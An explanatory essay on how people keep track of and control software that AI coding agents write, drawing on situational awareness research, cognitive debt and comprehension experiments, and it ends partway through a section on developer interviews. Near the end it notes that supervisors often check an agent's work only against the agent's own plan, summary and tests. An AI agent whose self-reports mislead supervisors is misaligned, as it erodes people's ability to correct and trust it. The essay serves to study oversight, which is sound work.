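# Keeping track of what AI agents build: outcome reviews, architectural coherence checks and aggregate dashboards

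## What it means to lose track of a system that AI agents build

A coding agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write, test and change software with little human input. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). People are still responsible for that code. They approve changes, sign off releases and respond when something breaks. But they may not know enough about the software to do those jobs, because agents produce code faster than anyone can read it.

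Suppose an engineer at an online shop reviews a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone has to check before it joins the main code. An AI agent has rewritten the code that retries failed card payments. The change is six hundred lines long, every test passes, and the agent's description is clear, so the engineer approves it. A week later, a colleague asks why the program now waits thirty seconds before retrying a card, and what happens if the customer closes the page in the meantime. Neither the engineer nor anyone else on the team knows.

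Working programmers describe similar problems. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources, most of them practitioners' articles, and found accounts of developers who approved changes they hadn't fully read and couldn't explain code that passed all its tests. One wrote that polished AI code prompts the thought "This seems fine." People who write about a problem are often those who have it, so the review can describe the problem but not show how common it is. Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately report no frequencies.

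### Perceiving, comprehending, projecting

The engineer lacks what human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call situational awareness. Mica Endsley defined it in 1995 by three levels. IEEE's reference page *Situational Awareness* lists them as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will probably happen to them next. The idea grew mainly out of aviation. For example, a pilot has to see the altitude reading, understand that it is too low for the terrain, and realise that the aircraft will hit a hillside in forty seconds.

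The levels carry over fairly well from aircraft to codebases. In the shop's case, perception is knowing that a retry routine exists and that an agent rewrote it on Tuesday. On a project where agents merge dozens of changes a day, a team may not know even that the program now contains two retry routines, or that one of them sends customers' addresses to an outside service.

Comprehension is knowing what the routine is for and how it fits with the rest of the system. Even with a perfect list of changed files, an engineer can't tell whether the thirty-second wait is there because the bank blocks rapid repeat attempts or whether the number is arbitrary.

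Most decisions about a system depend on predicting what it will do. The shop's owners may need to know whether it will charge people twice if the bank's system goes down for an hour on the busiest day of the year, or what will break if someone changes the format of order numbers. When agents work on the code, the owners also need to predict how the agents will change it. An agent that finds the retry routine, for example, may copy its pattern into refunds, subscriptions and gift cards.

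*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) identifies attention and working memory (the small store of things a person can keep in mind at once) as critical limits on awareness. A person's capacity for either does not increase as the software grows.

### What automation does to the people who watch it

Twelve years earlier, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how people become less able to control a system that mostly runs itself. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers automate a plant partly because they regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient. They then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machinery and taking over when it fails. But automation has removed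 the daily practice that made the operator good at taking over.

Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in after an alarm lacks that feel and acts on minimal information. Even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. A worse problem is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, so the operator can't check its decisions one by one as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, at what Bainbridge called a "meta-level", and she thought this task was impossible.

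An engineer who used to write payment code and now approves it has moved from operating to monitoring. A reviewer with a free afternoon can check a pull request line by line, whereas an operator might have to judge a failing reactor within seconds. But a queue of other pull requests brings back the conditions Bainbridge described. She also suggested that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely get to practise. If that's right, better coding agents won't ease the problem by themselves.

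In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this experimentally. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that works out decisions from stored rules, and looked at what happened when it failed. Low situational awareness went together with slower decisions, and how much control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people followed the program's answers instead of working them out. This suggests that showing people more information won't help much if they still do nothing with it, though one navigation task isn't enough to estimate how much awareness a software team would lose.

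Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide the out-of-the-loop problem into losing track of the automation and losing track of the system it runs. This division is useful for software because a manager may know that forty agents are busy and none has crashed, but know nothing about what they have built.

### The theory in the builders' heads

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985), which programmers still cite, describes what that manager would need to know. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" that forms in the programmers' minds while they work, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, people have a theory of an activity if they can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who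 has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of it deals with and why each piece is the way it is, and can respond sensibly when somebody wants it changed.

His best evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions that a machine can run. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, and received the annotated text, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that worked around facilities the compiler already had and would have ruined its structure, even though the documentation discussed those facilities at length. Group A saw the mistakes instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years on, the original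 structure was still visible, but many shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. The death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He also pointed out that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all behave correctly, but only some of these fit the program's theory. A test that checks only behaviour will therefore also pass the changes that don't fit.

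By this standard, some agent-written software was never alive, because no person ever built a theory of it. Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, attributes much of the current worry about agents to this.

Naur went further and held that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone. His cases show only that good documentation wasn't enough for motivated teams. Besides the compiler, he described a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories, whose fault-finders relied almost entirely on the annotated code and what they already knew. Neither case shows what happens when a team can question an AI model about the code all day, which Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, regards as a more reliable way to spread knowledge than a busy colleague's passing comments. It is still unsettled whether reading such answers builds a theory or only feels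 as if it does.

### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that got stuck in week eight of a semester-long software project for an entrepreneurship course. Simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey, who taught the course, talked with them, no one could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system should work together.

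Since the 1990s, programmers have used the term "technical debt" for the extra work that today's shortcuts in code will cause later. Storey describes two other kinds of debt. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software. Intent debt is the lack of an up-to-date written record of goals, constraints and reasons that people or agents could consult. If the shop's retry logic exists in three slightly different copies, the shop has technical debt. If nobody can say how retries interact with refunds, the team has cognitive debt. If the shop once decided never to charge a card twice without asking, but nobody wrote that down, it has intent debt, and the next agent to change the routine will have no record of the decision.

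These debts can make one another worse. Without the reasons behind a system's design, newcomers find it harder to understand, and people who don't understand a system make poor changes to it. Storey suggests that AI may reduce some debts while increasing others, since agents can tidy code and write tests even as the team's understanding declines. If so, a clean codebase is not evidence that anyone understands it. She is also wary of letting AI write the explanations, because a team can end up with documentation but little understanding of the system.

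Tavantzis and colleagues define cognitive debt in a more usable way, as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding they need for present or future work on the software. Missing understanding counts as debt only if that work requires it. Researchers have begun to measure such gaps in experiments. People may not notice the gap in their own understanding. Storey cites Shaw and Nave, who found that what they call cognitive surrender, the habit of accepting AI output with minimal scrutiny, raises people's confidence even when the AI is wrong.

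An obvious objection is that teams never understood their software anyway. Programmers have always used libraries they couldn't have written and pasted in solutions they only half understood. Storey concedes that no one developer ever understood the whole of a large system, and says what mattered was that enough understanding existed somewhere in the team. Haldar goes further and argues that every useful abstraction lets people forget what lies beneath it. For example, nobody inspects the machine code that a compiler emits. He adds that debt is also what finance people call leverage, and that a start-up racing to find customers may be right to take on plenty of it.

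The objection does show that nobody has to understand everything, but somebody still has to understand enough. When a programmer in 2015 used a library without understanding it, the person who wrote it could usually explain it. With agent-written code, there may be no such person. People can trust compilers because they follow a defined language predictably, and Haldar himself grants that in most cases people can't yet treat agents that way. He sees the danger as lying in between, where there is enough automation to distance people from the code but not enough to justify trusting it. How much understanding is enough must depend on what the software does. Some practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review would accept a shallow grasp of a throwaway prototype, while others single out authentication, payments, data deletion and database migrations as places where a human has to own the code.

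### Control in name and control in fact

A person has nominal control of a system when they have formal authority over it but lack the information, time or ability to use that authority well. Meaningful control also requires enough understanding and power to change what the system does. The engineer at the shop had only nominal control, even though they could have clicked "reject" instead of "approve".

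The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) found that many people accepted the principle but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. They argue that being "in the loop" can't be sufficient, because a person may be present and able to act, yet lack the information or the options to affect the outcome, as when the whole job is to push a button when a light goes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

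A system satisfies tracking if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people concerned and to the relevant facts of the world, and would change to match if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed never to fail at telling wolves from huskies, but was relying on the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Software can also pass its tests without satisfying tracking. If every test uses a card that fails once and then works, the retry routine can pass them all and still not serve the shop's reason for having it, which is to collect payments without charging anybody twice.

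Tracing requires that people can follow an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Responsibility may lie with a decision made well before the event. A drunk driver can't drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink. Similarly, if a manager decided last spring to merge more code than the team could absorb, the engineer who can't follow today's pull request may be the wrong person to blame. An approval log does little to settle who is responsible, because it records only who clicked the button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that designers have a duty to let users check whether a system will allow them to do what they ought to do.

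Neither condition requires anyone to read the code. A system can count as under human control even if it responds to the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers rather than its operator's. This leaves room for disagreement about how deeply people must understand a system, which matters largely because they can't read all the code. Bodkin and colleagues hold that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and want proof that the people responsible for a piece of work collectively understand all its key aspects. Monperrus agrees that human approval of agent-written code becomes a rubber stamp, but concludes that independent agents should review most changes, and that people should step in for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally accountable.

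### How long it takes to read the code

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change before it joins the main code. It has been a formal discipline since 1976, when Michael Fagan described code inspections at IBM. Monperrus lists its goals as finding defects, enforcing style, passing knowledge between colleagues and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. The last two come from people reading the code, so reading speed affects them as well as the finding of defects.

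Good figures for that speed are old. Over ten months ending in 2006, fifty developers at Cisco reviewed every change to a conferencing product, covering 3.2 million lines in 2,500 reviews. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* puts the fastest advisable pace at about 400 to 500 lines an hour and the longest useful session at sixty to ninety minutes. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the Cisco engineers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less. The company that ran the study sells code review software, so the figures call for some caution, but independent work points to an even slower pace. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs, allowed for differences in developers' ability, and found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate. Even at that rate,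 code reviews caught only somewhat more than half of the defects.

If agents add 10,000 lines to a project every working day, reading one day's output takes 50 person-hours at Kemerer and Paulk's rate of 200 lines an hour, 33 at 300 lines an hour, and 20 at 500. AgileConnection's article suggests that anyone who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code, and even at that speed the day's output would take one person ten hours to read.

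Reviewers also can't spend the whole day reading code. According to Monperrus, developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review. In an eight-hour day that is 48 to 72 minutes, enough for 240 to 360 lines at the careful rate. Covering 10,000 lines in a day would take between 28 and 42 developers, each of whom would see around 3 percent of the new code. Together they might still understand the system well enough if they talked to each other a great deal.

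These sums are rough, because the rates come from human-written code and measure how well people find defects, which isn't the same as understanding a design. Repetitive code probably also reads faster. Much of what agents write never reaches the project. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a dataset of coding sessions, SWE-chat, in which only 44 percent of agent-produced code survived into saved changes. If the 10,000 lines are raw output, about 4,400 remain, and reading them takes 15 hours, which would still occupy two people full-time. *Beyond Code Generation* concludes that requiring a human to read every line would limit agents to the pace of human review, and recommends matching the amount of checking to the risk of the change.

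### Three ways to keep track without reading everything

Most alternatives to reading the code rely on tests. A test runs some part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with what should have happened. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the result is correct, such as a fixed value, a written specification, an older version of the program or a person's judgement. If the oracle is wrong, passing the test is not evidence that the software works. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) reports on round-tables in Singapore and New York, each with roughly thirty to forty researchers and practitioners. Participants had come to see manual review as an unreliable safeguard, because developers accept AI-written code with little scrutiny. Roychoudhury and colleagues expect the defining human skill to be judging whether specifications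 capture what people want. These views are expert opinion, not measurement. Relying on that skill would move human effort from the code to the oracle, as the mechanisms below do to varying degrees. Matching each mechanism to Endsley's levels is an analytic aid, not an experimental finding.

An outcome review compares what the software does with what people wanted, without necessarily looking at the code. At the shop, a reviewer might list the outcomes that matter (no customer pays twice, a failed payment produces a clear message), run the program against a simulated bank that keeps dropping its connection, check last month's refunds and complaints, and then accept the work or send it back. This can help the reviewer understand how the system behaves and predict what it will do in circumstances close to the ones tested. It reveals little about how the system works internally, so a reviewer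 may establish that double charging doesn't happen without knowing what would cause it.

An architectural coherence check tests whether the parts of a system still fit its intended structure and rules. For example, the shop's lead engineer might decide that only the payments module may contact the bank, and a program would then scan every pull request and block any that breaks the rule. Programmers call automated versions architectural fitness functions, and OpenAI relied on checks of this kind for a product of about a million lines of code. The check directly helps perception by reporting when something has moved out of place. Its indirect benefit may be greater. As long as the rules hold, an engineer's picture of the system from last year stays roughly true, and the engineer can still work out which parts a change can affect. However, a program can enforce only the rules that somebody managed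 to state, and in the case of Naur's compiler, group B's patches violated a design that existed as prose and know-how.

An aggregate dashboard condenses the activity and results of many agents or checks into a few figures and alerts, such as changes merged today, share of tests passing, errors per thousand payments, and agents waiting for an answer. It lets people perceive far more activity than they could read through, and a trend line allows some rough projection of whatever is on the chart. Many of the figures are proxies, used because they are easier to measure than the outcome that matters. One practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review said that metrics for cognitive debt capture only "the infrastructure for understanding". Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse people, that somebody has to notice when the alarm system itself fails, and that automatic control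 can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. These warnings apply almost directly to dashboards. For example, if agents at the shop respond to every dip in successful payments by adding another retry, the success rate on the dashboard will hold steady while the connection to the bank gets worse.

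## Experiments on how well developers understand AI-written code

Respondents to the survey in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that programmers lose track of what their code is supposed to do more often when they work with AI. Several research groups have now checked such reports with experiments that give people a programming task, let some of them use AI, and then test how well each person understands the result. These experiments are the most direct measurements of cognitive debt so far.

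### Searching for planted errors

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well people understand code they wrote themselves, code they produced with an AI chatbot, and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers who all knew at least basic Java. Each worked under all three conditions (a crossover design), so the results don't depend on one group having better programmers.

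Each of the three tasks required one method, a named block of code that does a single job. One method removed the last line break from a piece of text, another turned percentages into grades, and the third calculated invoices from the type of customer and the size of the order. Participants read a task's description before they learned whether they would solve it alone, solve it with the chatbot or skip it. The researchers had told them the study was about code quality and efficiency so that they wouldn't study the code as if for an exam. Participants whose solution failed the researchers' tests got a hint and tried again.

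The experimenter then planted four errors in each solution, for example by swapping a plus for a minus or reversing a condition. Participants searched for them with no outside help. The unseen code contained five errors.

| | Own code | Code produced with the chatbot | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
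| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants were about 20 percent faster on their own code than on chatbot code, and found about 11 percent more of the errors. In a statistical model that adjusted for the task, the order and each person's skill, time per error was 21.7 percent lower for self-written code (p = 0.043, only just under the usual threshold of 0.05). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 38 percent, so the true advantage could be trivial or substantial.

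The difference between chatbot code and unseen code is much more certain. Participants needed 52.3 percent less time per error in code they had produced with the chatbot than in unseen code (p < 0.001). An AI model had also written the unseen solutions to two of the three tasks, so AI authorship alone can't explain why people found unseen code harder. Participants evidently learned a good deal from prompting, judging the answers and getting the code to work.

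The chatbot also cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. Saving ten minutes seems to outweigh a search that takes thirty seconds longer, at least for a single method, but people also missed more errors. They don't seem to have spent the saved time on checking. Screen recordings show that about as many people ran the test suite with the chatbot (27) as without it (25), and ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially.

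It is less clear whether the search measures understanding. Participants said they recognised 59.3 percent of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3 percent in chatbot code. Someone can notice that a line has changed without knowing what it does. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that people who rated their understanding of a solution higher also found its errors faster.

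### Questions about the code, and changes to it

Most experiments of this kind use a chatbot, but Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested a coding agent that edits files directly. They gave 54 computer science students up to fifty minutes to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe, with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half used the agent. The others had a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to adapt these or write the code themselves. The study therefore compares two kinds of AI help and has no group that worked without AI.

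Afterwards the students answered twelve questions about their own code, which they could no longer see apart from the snippets in the questions. The questions covered which functions the code contained, which of two equivalent snippets was the student's, what a snippet was for, and what would happen to the game if it changed. Agent users had built more accurate sites in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They did worse on every type of question except those about the effects of a change, where the groups showed no clear difference.

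The students then had twenty minutes to add colours for the symbols, a reset button and a way to win by taking all four corners. Everyone had only the restricted chatbot. Students who had used the agent did about as well as the others. According to Balepur and colleagues' analysis, the agent users' more complete starting code helped them about as much as their weaker understanding of it hurt them. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign levels of understanding, so other differences between the students may account for part of the apparent effect of understanding.

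The gap in recall lasts at least two days. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) tested 55 students in Sydney, who solved three short problems in C with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89 percent on the problems, against 69 percent for the other group. But on questions about the work, it scored 41 percent against 53 immediately afterwards, and 39 against 52 after 48 hours. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, which suggests that the ChatGPT users had taken in less to begin with.

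Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a skill that developers could use again on later projects. They asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to write two features with Trio, a Python library for handling several operations at once. None of them knew the library. One group had an AI assistant that would write the whole solution on request, and the other coded by hand. On a quiz without AI a few minutes later, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group averaged 67 percent (p = 0.01). The largest gap was on questions about finding and explaining faults. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

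### Two studies without a clear gap

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, used a more realistic program and found almost no difference in comprehension with and without AI. Their 21 participants, all students, had to add user registration to an online shop with about 250 files, which meant changing at least five files. Eleven of the students could use ChatGPT. Afterwards, all the students sketched how the relevant parts of the system fitted together and answered multiple-choice questions. The average comprehension score was 0.59 out of 1 with AI and 0.62 without.

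An experiment with so few people could easily miss a real gap. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores suggests the true difference could be up to about 0.25 in favour of working without AI, or about 0.2 in favour of working with it. A gap as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found is within that range.

Alakmeh and colleagues think the averages hide differences in how people rely on AI, and sorted their participants into three types. Eight "AI-steered" developers couldn't consistently understand the system or plan the change without AI, and averaged 0.36 on comprehension. Ten "understanding-gated" developers did both themselves but tended to need AI to carry out the plan, and averaged 0.76. Three self-sufficient developers needed no AI at any stage and averaged 0.73.

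The method itself produces some of these differences, because the researchers sorted participants partly by the quality of their sketches. Three of the eight AI-steered participants had no AI during the main task. The label describes a person's skills and habits, so these results can't show that using AI caused the low scores.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) also found no significant difference in comprehension in *Faster but Not Wiser*. Fifteen graduate students added features to a sports web application of about 3,800 lines, first without GitHub Copilot (an AI coding assistant) and then with it. They passed an average of 4.2 of 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it, but their comprehension scores were 7.86 out of 15 without it and 7.27 with it (p = 0.59). The students already knew the application by the second round, so they should have scored higher. Copilot may have cancelled out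 that advantage, but tiredness could have too.

Even so, both studies give managers a reason not to assume that people understand the work they submit. One of Qiao and colleagues' participants passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer, but scored 5 out of 15 on comprehension. In Balepur and colleagues' agent group, less skilled students submitted sites as accurate as those of skilled students, but understood their own sites less well.

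### How people used the AI

Some people in these experiments used AI and still understood the code well. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their AI group and identified six ways of working, for which Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, gives these averages:

| Way of using the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
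| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find faults and check the code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as those who coded by hand. Only two people generated code first and asked about it later, which is too few to recommend that approach. But staying engaged seems to take little extra time, since people who asked only about concepts took about two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything.

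The Rostock experiment had similar results. Oertel and colleagues measured how much of each person's final code came straight from the chatbot, and how much of the task description the person had pasted into prompts. People who scored higher on either measure tended to find errors more slowly, and those who scored high on both were slower than the two separate effects would predict (p = 0.002). The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. Practice with AI tools didn't seem to help, since participants who rated themselves as more proficient with them were slower to find errors in chatbot code.

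Checking the code may help developers understand it. Qiao and colleagues divided their students at the median comprehension score and compared how each half used Copilot. The higher-scoring half switched from writing code to inspecting it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the lower-scoring half. The lower-scoring half spent 24 percent of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8 percent for the higher-scoring half. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, seven students who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78 percent on the questions, while six who let edits go through automatically averaged 62 percent. Both groups scored below the average for students who had written their own code with the chatbot's help.

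These patterns don't show that changing habits would improve anyone's understanding, because the researchers didn't assign participants a way of working. People who already understand code may check it more often because they know what to look for. The careful reviewers in Balepur and colleagues' experiment had also done better on a skills quiz beforehand. The evidence on asking for explanations conflicts. Engineers who asked for them did well in Shen and Tamkin's study, but the six students who asked Balepur and colleagues' agent to explain the codebase had the lowest average of any prompting style. Asking for an explanation of a whole project may teach less than asking about a line one is about to use, or the difference may be chance.

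Participants were partly aware of the gap. In both the Rostock experiment and Balepur and colleagues', those who thought they understood their code better usually did. This is more encouraging than Storey's warning that AI can raise confidence even when it is wrong. Some Rostock participants said in interviews that they had changed how they work because of the gap. Six spend extra time understanding the AI's solutions, seven ask for smaller pieces of code at a time, and seven avoid AI-written code in hobby projects or when learning something new. Balepur and colleagues' students recognised that they understood their code less well with the agent, but still preferred using it. One rarely reviewed its edits, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run."

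### What short experiments leave out

The participants were mostly students or junior engineers working on small programs or a small part of a larger one. The AI models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Alakmeh and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1. The Rostock chatbot ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, with reasoning turned off.

Better models could widen or narrow the gap. Oertel and colleagues point out that people step in less when the AI makes fewer mistakes, and so may learn less. Five of their participants said that their own mistakes during the programming task had taught them where to look for errors later, and a developer whose agent gets everything right the first time doesn't learn this. But Oertel and colleagues also note that a stronger model may write code closer to what people expected.

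None of the researchers followed a team for months, so their experiments don't show whether small gaps in understanding add up over hundreds of changes or whether people catch up as they keep working on the same system. Developers also forget code they wrote themselves, so part of the advantage of having written it probably fades.

In a team, most of the code any one person meets is somebody else's. The closest thing to a colleague's code in these experiments is the unseen code at Rostock, and people understood chatbot code far better than that. A team may therefore lose little if someone works closely on each AI-assisted change. But a person supervising dozens of agents may never have looked at most of the code, so the unseen condition is a better guide for them. In that condition, participants missed a third of the errors and took 2.7 times as long to find each one as in their own code.

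### Does control depend on comprehension?

The worry behind these experiments is that people who understand less of a system have less control over it. But they have less control only if they need the missing knowledge to notice that something is wrong or to get it changed.

The Rostock experiment comes closest to testing whether people notice errors in AI-written code. Participants missed 20 percent of the errors in chatbot code and 11.5 percent in their own. But ordinary tests often catch errors like these, such as a reversed condition or a wrong sign, and a supervisor can usually run the software as well as read it. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who had used an agent extended their sites about as well as the other students, despite understanding the sites less and having to work without the agent. In most jobs, they could have asked the agent to make a change such as adding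 a reset button.

However, an agent can't always help. Six of the Rostock participants described loops in which they pasted an error message into an AI tool, got new code, and pasted in the next error message. In Alakmeh and colleagues' study, four of the five AI-steered developers with ChatGPT finished the registration task, and none of the three without it did. None of the eight could then add a similar login feature without outside help. These developers are in the position of Bainbridge's plant operators, who have to take over just when the automation has failed. A person who can work on the system only through the agent also has little basis for doubting the agent's account of what went wrong.

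One reply is that a supervisor needs a different kind of understanding from an author. The owner of the online shop in the earlier example needs to know that no customer may pay twice, what else depends on the retry routine and how to switch it off, but doesn't need to remember what its functions are called. Half of Balepur and colleagues' questions tested that sort of detail. On the questions about the effects of changing the code, agent users did about as well as the other participants. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people may be able to understand how a website behaves without understanding its code, but also that these questions may have been too easy. The second explanation looks more likely, because one question asked what would happen if a rule for centring part of the page disappeared, and anybody who knows how web pages work could answer that without seeing the page.

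The understanding-gated developers are better evidence for the reply. Most of them sketched the shop's architecture accurately, yet only three of the ten finished the first task and none finished the second. They knew how the system fitted together but couldn't write the change, so they might supervise well if a capable agent did the writing.

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and observed 14 at work. Understanding code was associated with having written it or sharing the team's conventions, but not with seniority. If this holds more widely, supervisors could understand much of the code that agents write, provided the agents follow the team's conventions.

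But delegating the code doesn't by itself give developers the understanding a supervisor needs. Seven of the eight AI-steered developers drew incomplete or wrongly connected diagrams, so they lacked the overview as well as the detail. Shen and Tamkin's AI group was weakest at diagnosing faults, which a supervisor must sometimes do even if an agent makes the repair. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to people.

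That judgement seems to depend partly on ordinary programming ability. In the Rostock study, participants spent 37 percent less time per error for each point higher they rated their coding skill on a five-point scale. Balepur and colleagues also found that background skill predicted comprehension among agent users. Most of today's experienced supervisors learned to program by writing code. Their successors may write less, and no experiment has shown whether reviewing agents' work can replace that practice.

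Researchers have begun to separate these kinds of understanding. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), for instance, scores people's grasp of the process and of the solution separately. A direct test of control could show people an agent's change that passes every test but breaks something the owner cares about, then record whether they notice, can say what should happen instead, and can get the agent to do it. Comparing people who wrote the original code with people who had only a good map of the system would help show what a supervisor needs to know.

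The answer probably depends on the kind of failure. A shop employee who knows nothing about the code can spot a wrong total on a receipt and have it fixed. But if the shop charges a customer twice only when the bank's connection drops during a payment, someone has to know this can happen before they can ask an agent to prevent it.

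## Approval and code review when agents outpace the reviewers

At work, developers decide for themselves how closely to check an agent's code, usually with other work waiting. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on hour-long interviews with 17 developers, held in July and August 2025, about how they supervise coding agents. Thirteen had at least seven years' programming experience, and most used agents every day. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk.

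### Before, during and after a run

Much of the supervision happens before the agent starts. Developers write a file of standing instructions, list things the agent must never delete, or confine it to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can't damage anything important. Many then draft a plan with the agent and break the job into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer learned to stay involved after seeing agents make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it, and decide differently hours later. Another, though, had barely changed the default settings.

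Most people never read the agent's reasoning as it ran, and those who looked at the log only skimmed it. They noticed problems through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent mid-run often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people skipped monitoring because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. If so, their habits are a poor guide to supervising an agent that runs all night.

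The developers talked most about reviewing the result afterwards. How strictly they did this depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions in meetings based on that developer's exact knowledge of how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. After each correction, the developer has to reread the whole change, because an agent that fixes one thing may also change others.

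To cope, they took shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed summaries and function names, or asked the agent to draw a diagram of its own changes. When they knew too little to judge, they trusted the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that all of them "looked legit".

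Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since agents will always produce more than people can take in. But the agent writes the plan, the summary and the diagram, and often the tests too, so a developer who relies on them is checking the agent's work against the agent's own account. The researchers didn't inspect anyone's code, so the interviews can't show how many faults get through this way.

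### Accepting code that nobody can explain

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more. All of them build software engineering agents, and 18 of the 20 interviewees also use such agents in their daily work. One interviewee said that a week's commits (saved changes) used to contain a few hundred lines but now ran to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had begun to give up on reading them. Reading that much code at Kemerer and Paulk's careful rate of 200 lines an hour would take 50 to 100 hours. At another interviewee's organisation, AI-generated code was on course to grow from about four million lines a year to fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase.

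The code was also hard to read. Interviewees said agents tend to add another condition to an already long function instead of reorganising it. Agents also leave the old version of a feature beside the new one, so a reader has to understand both.

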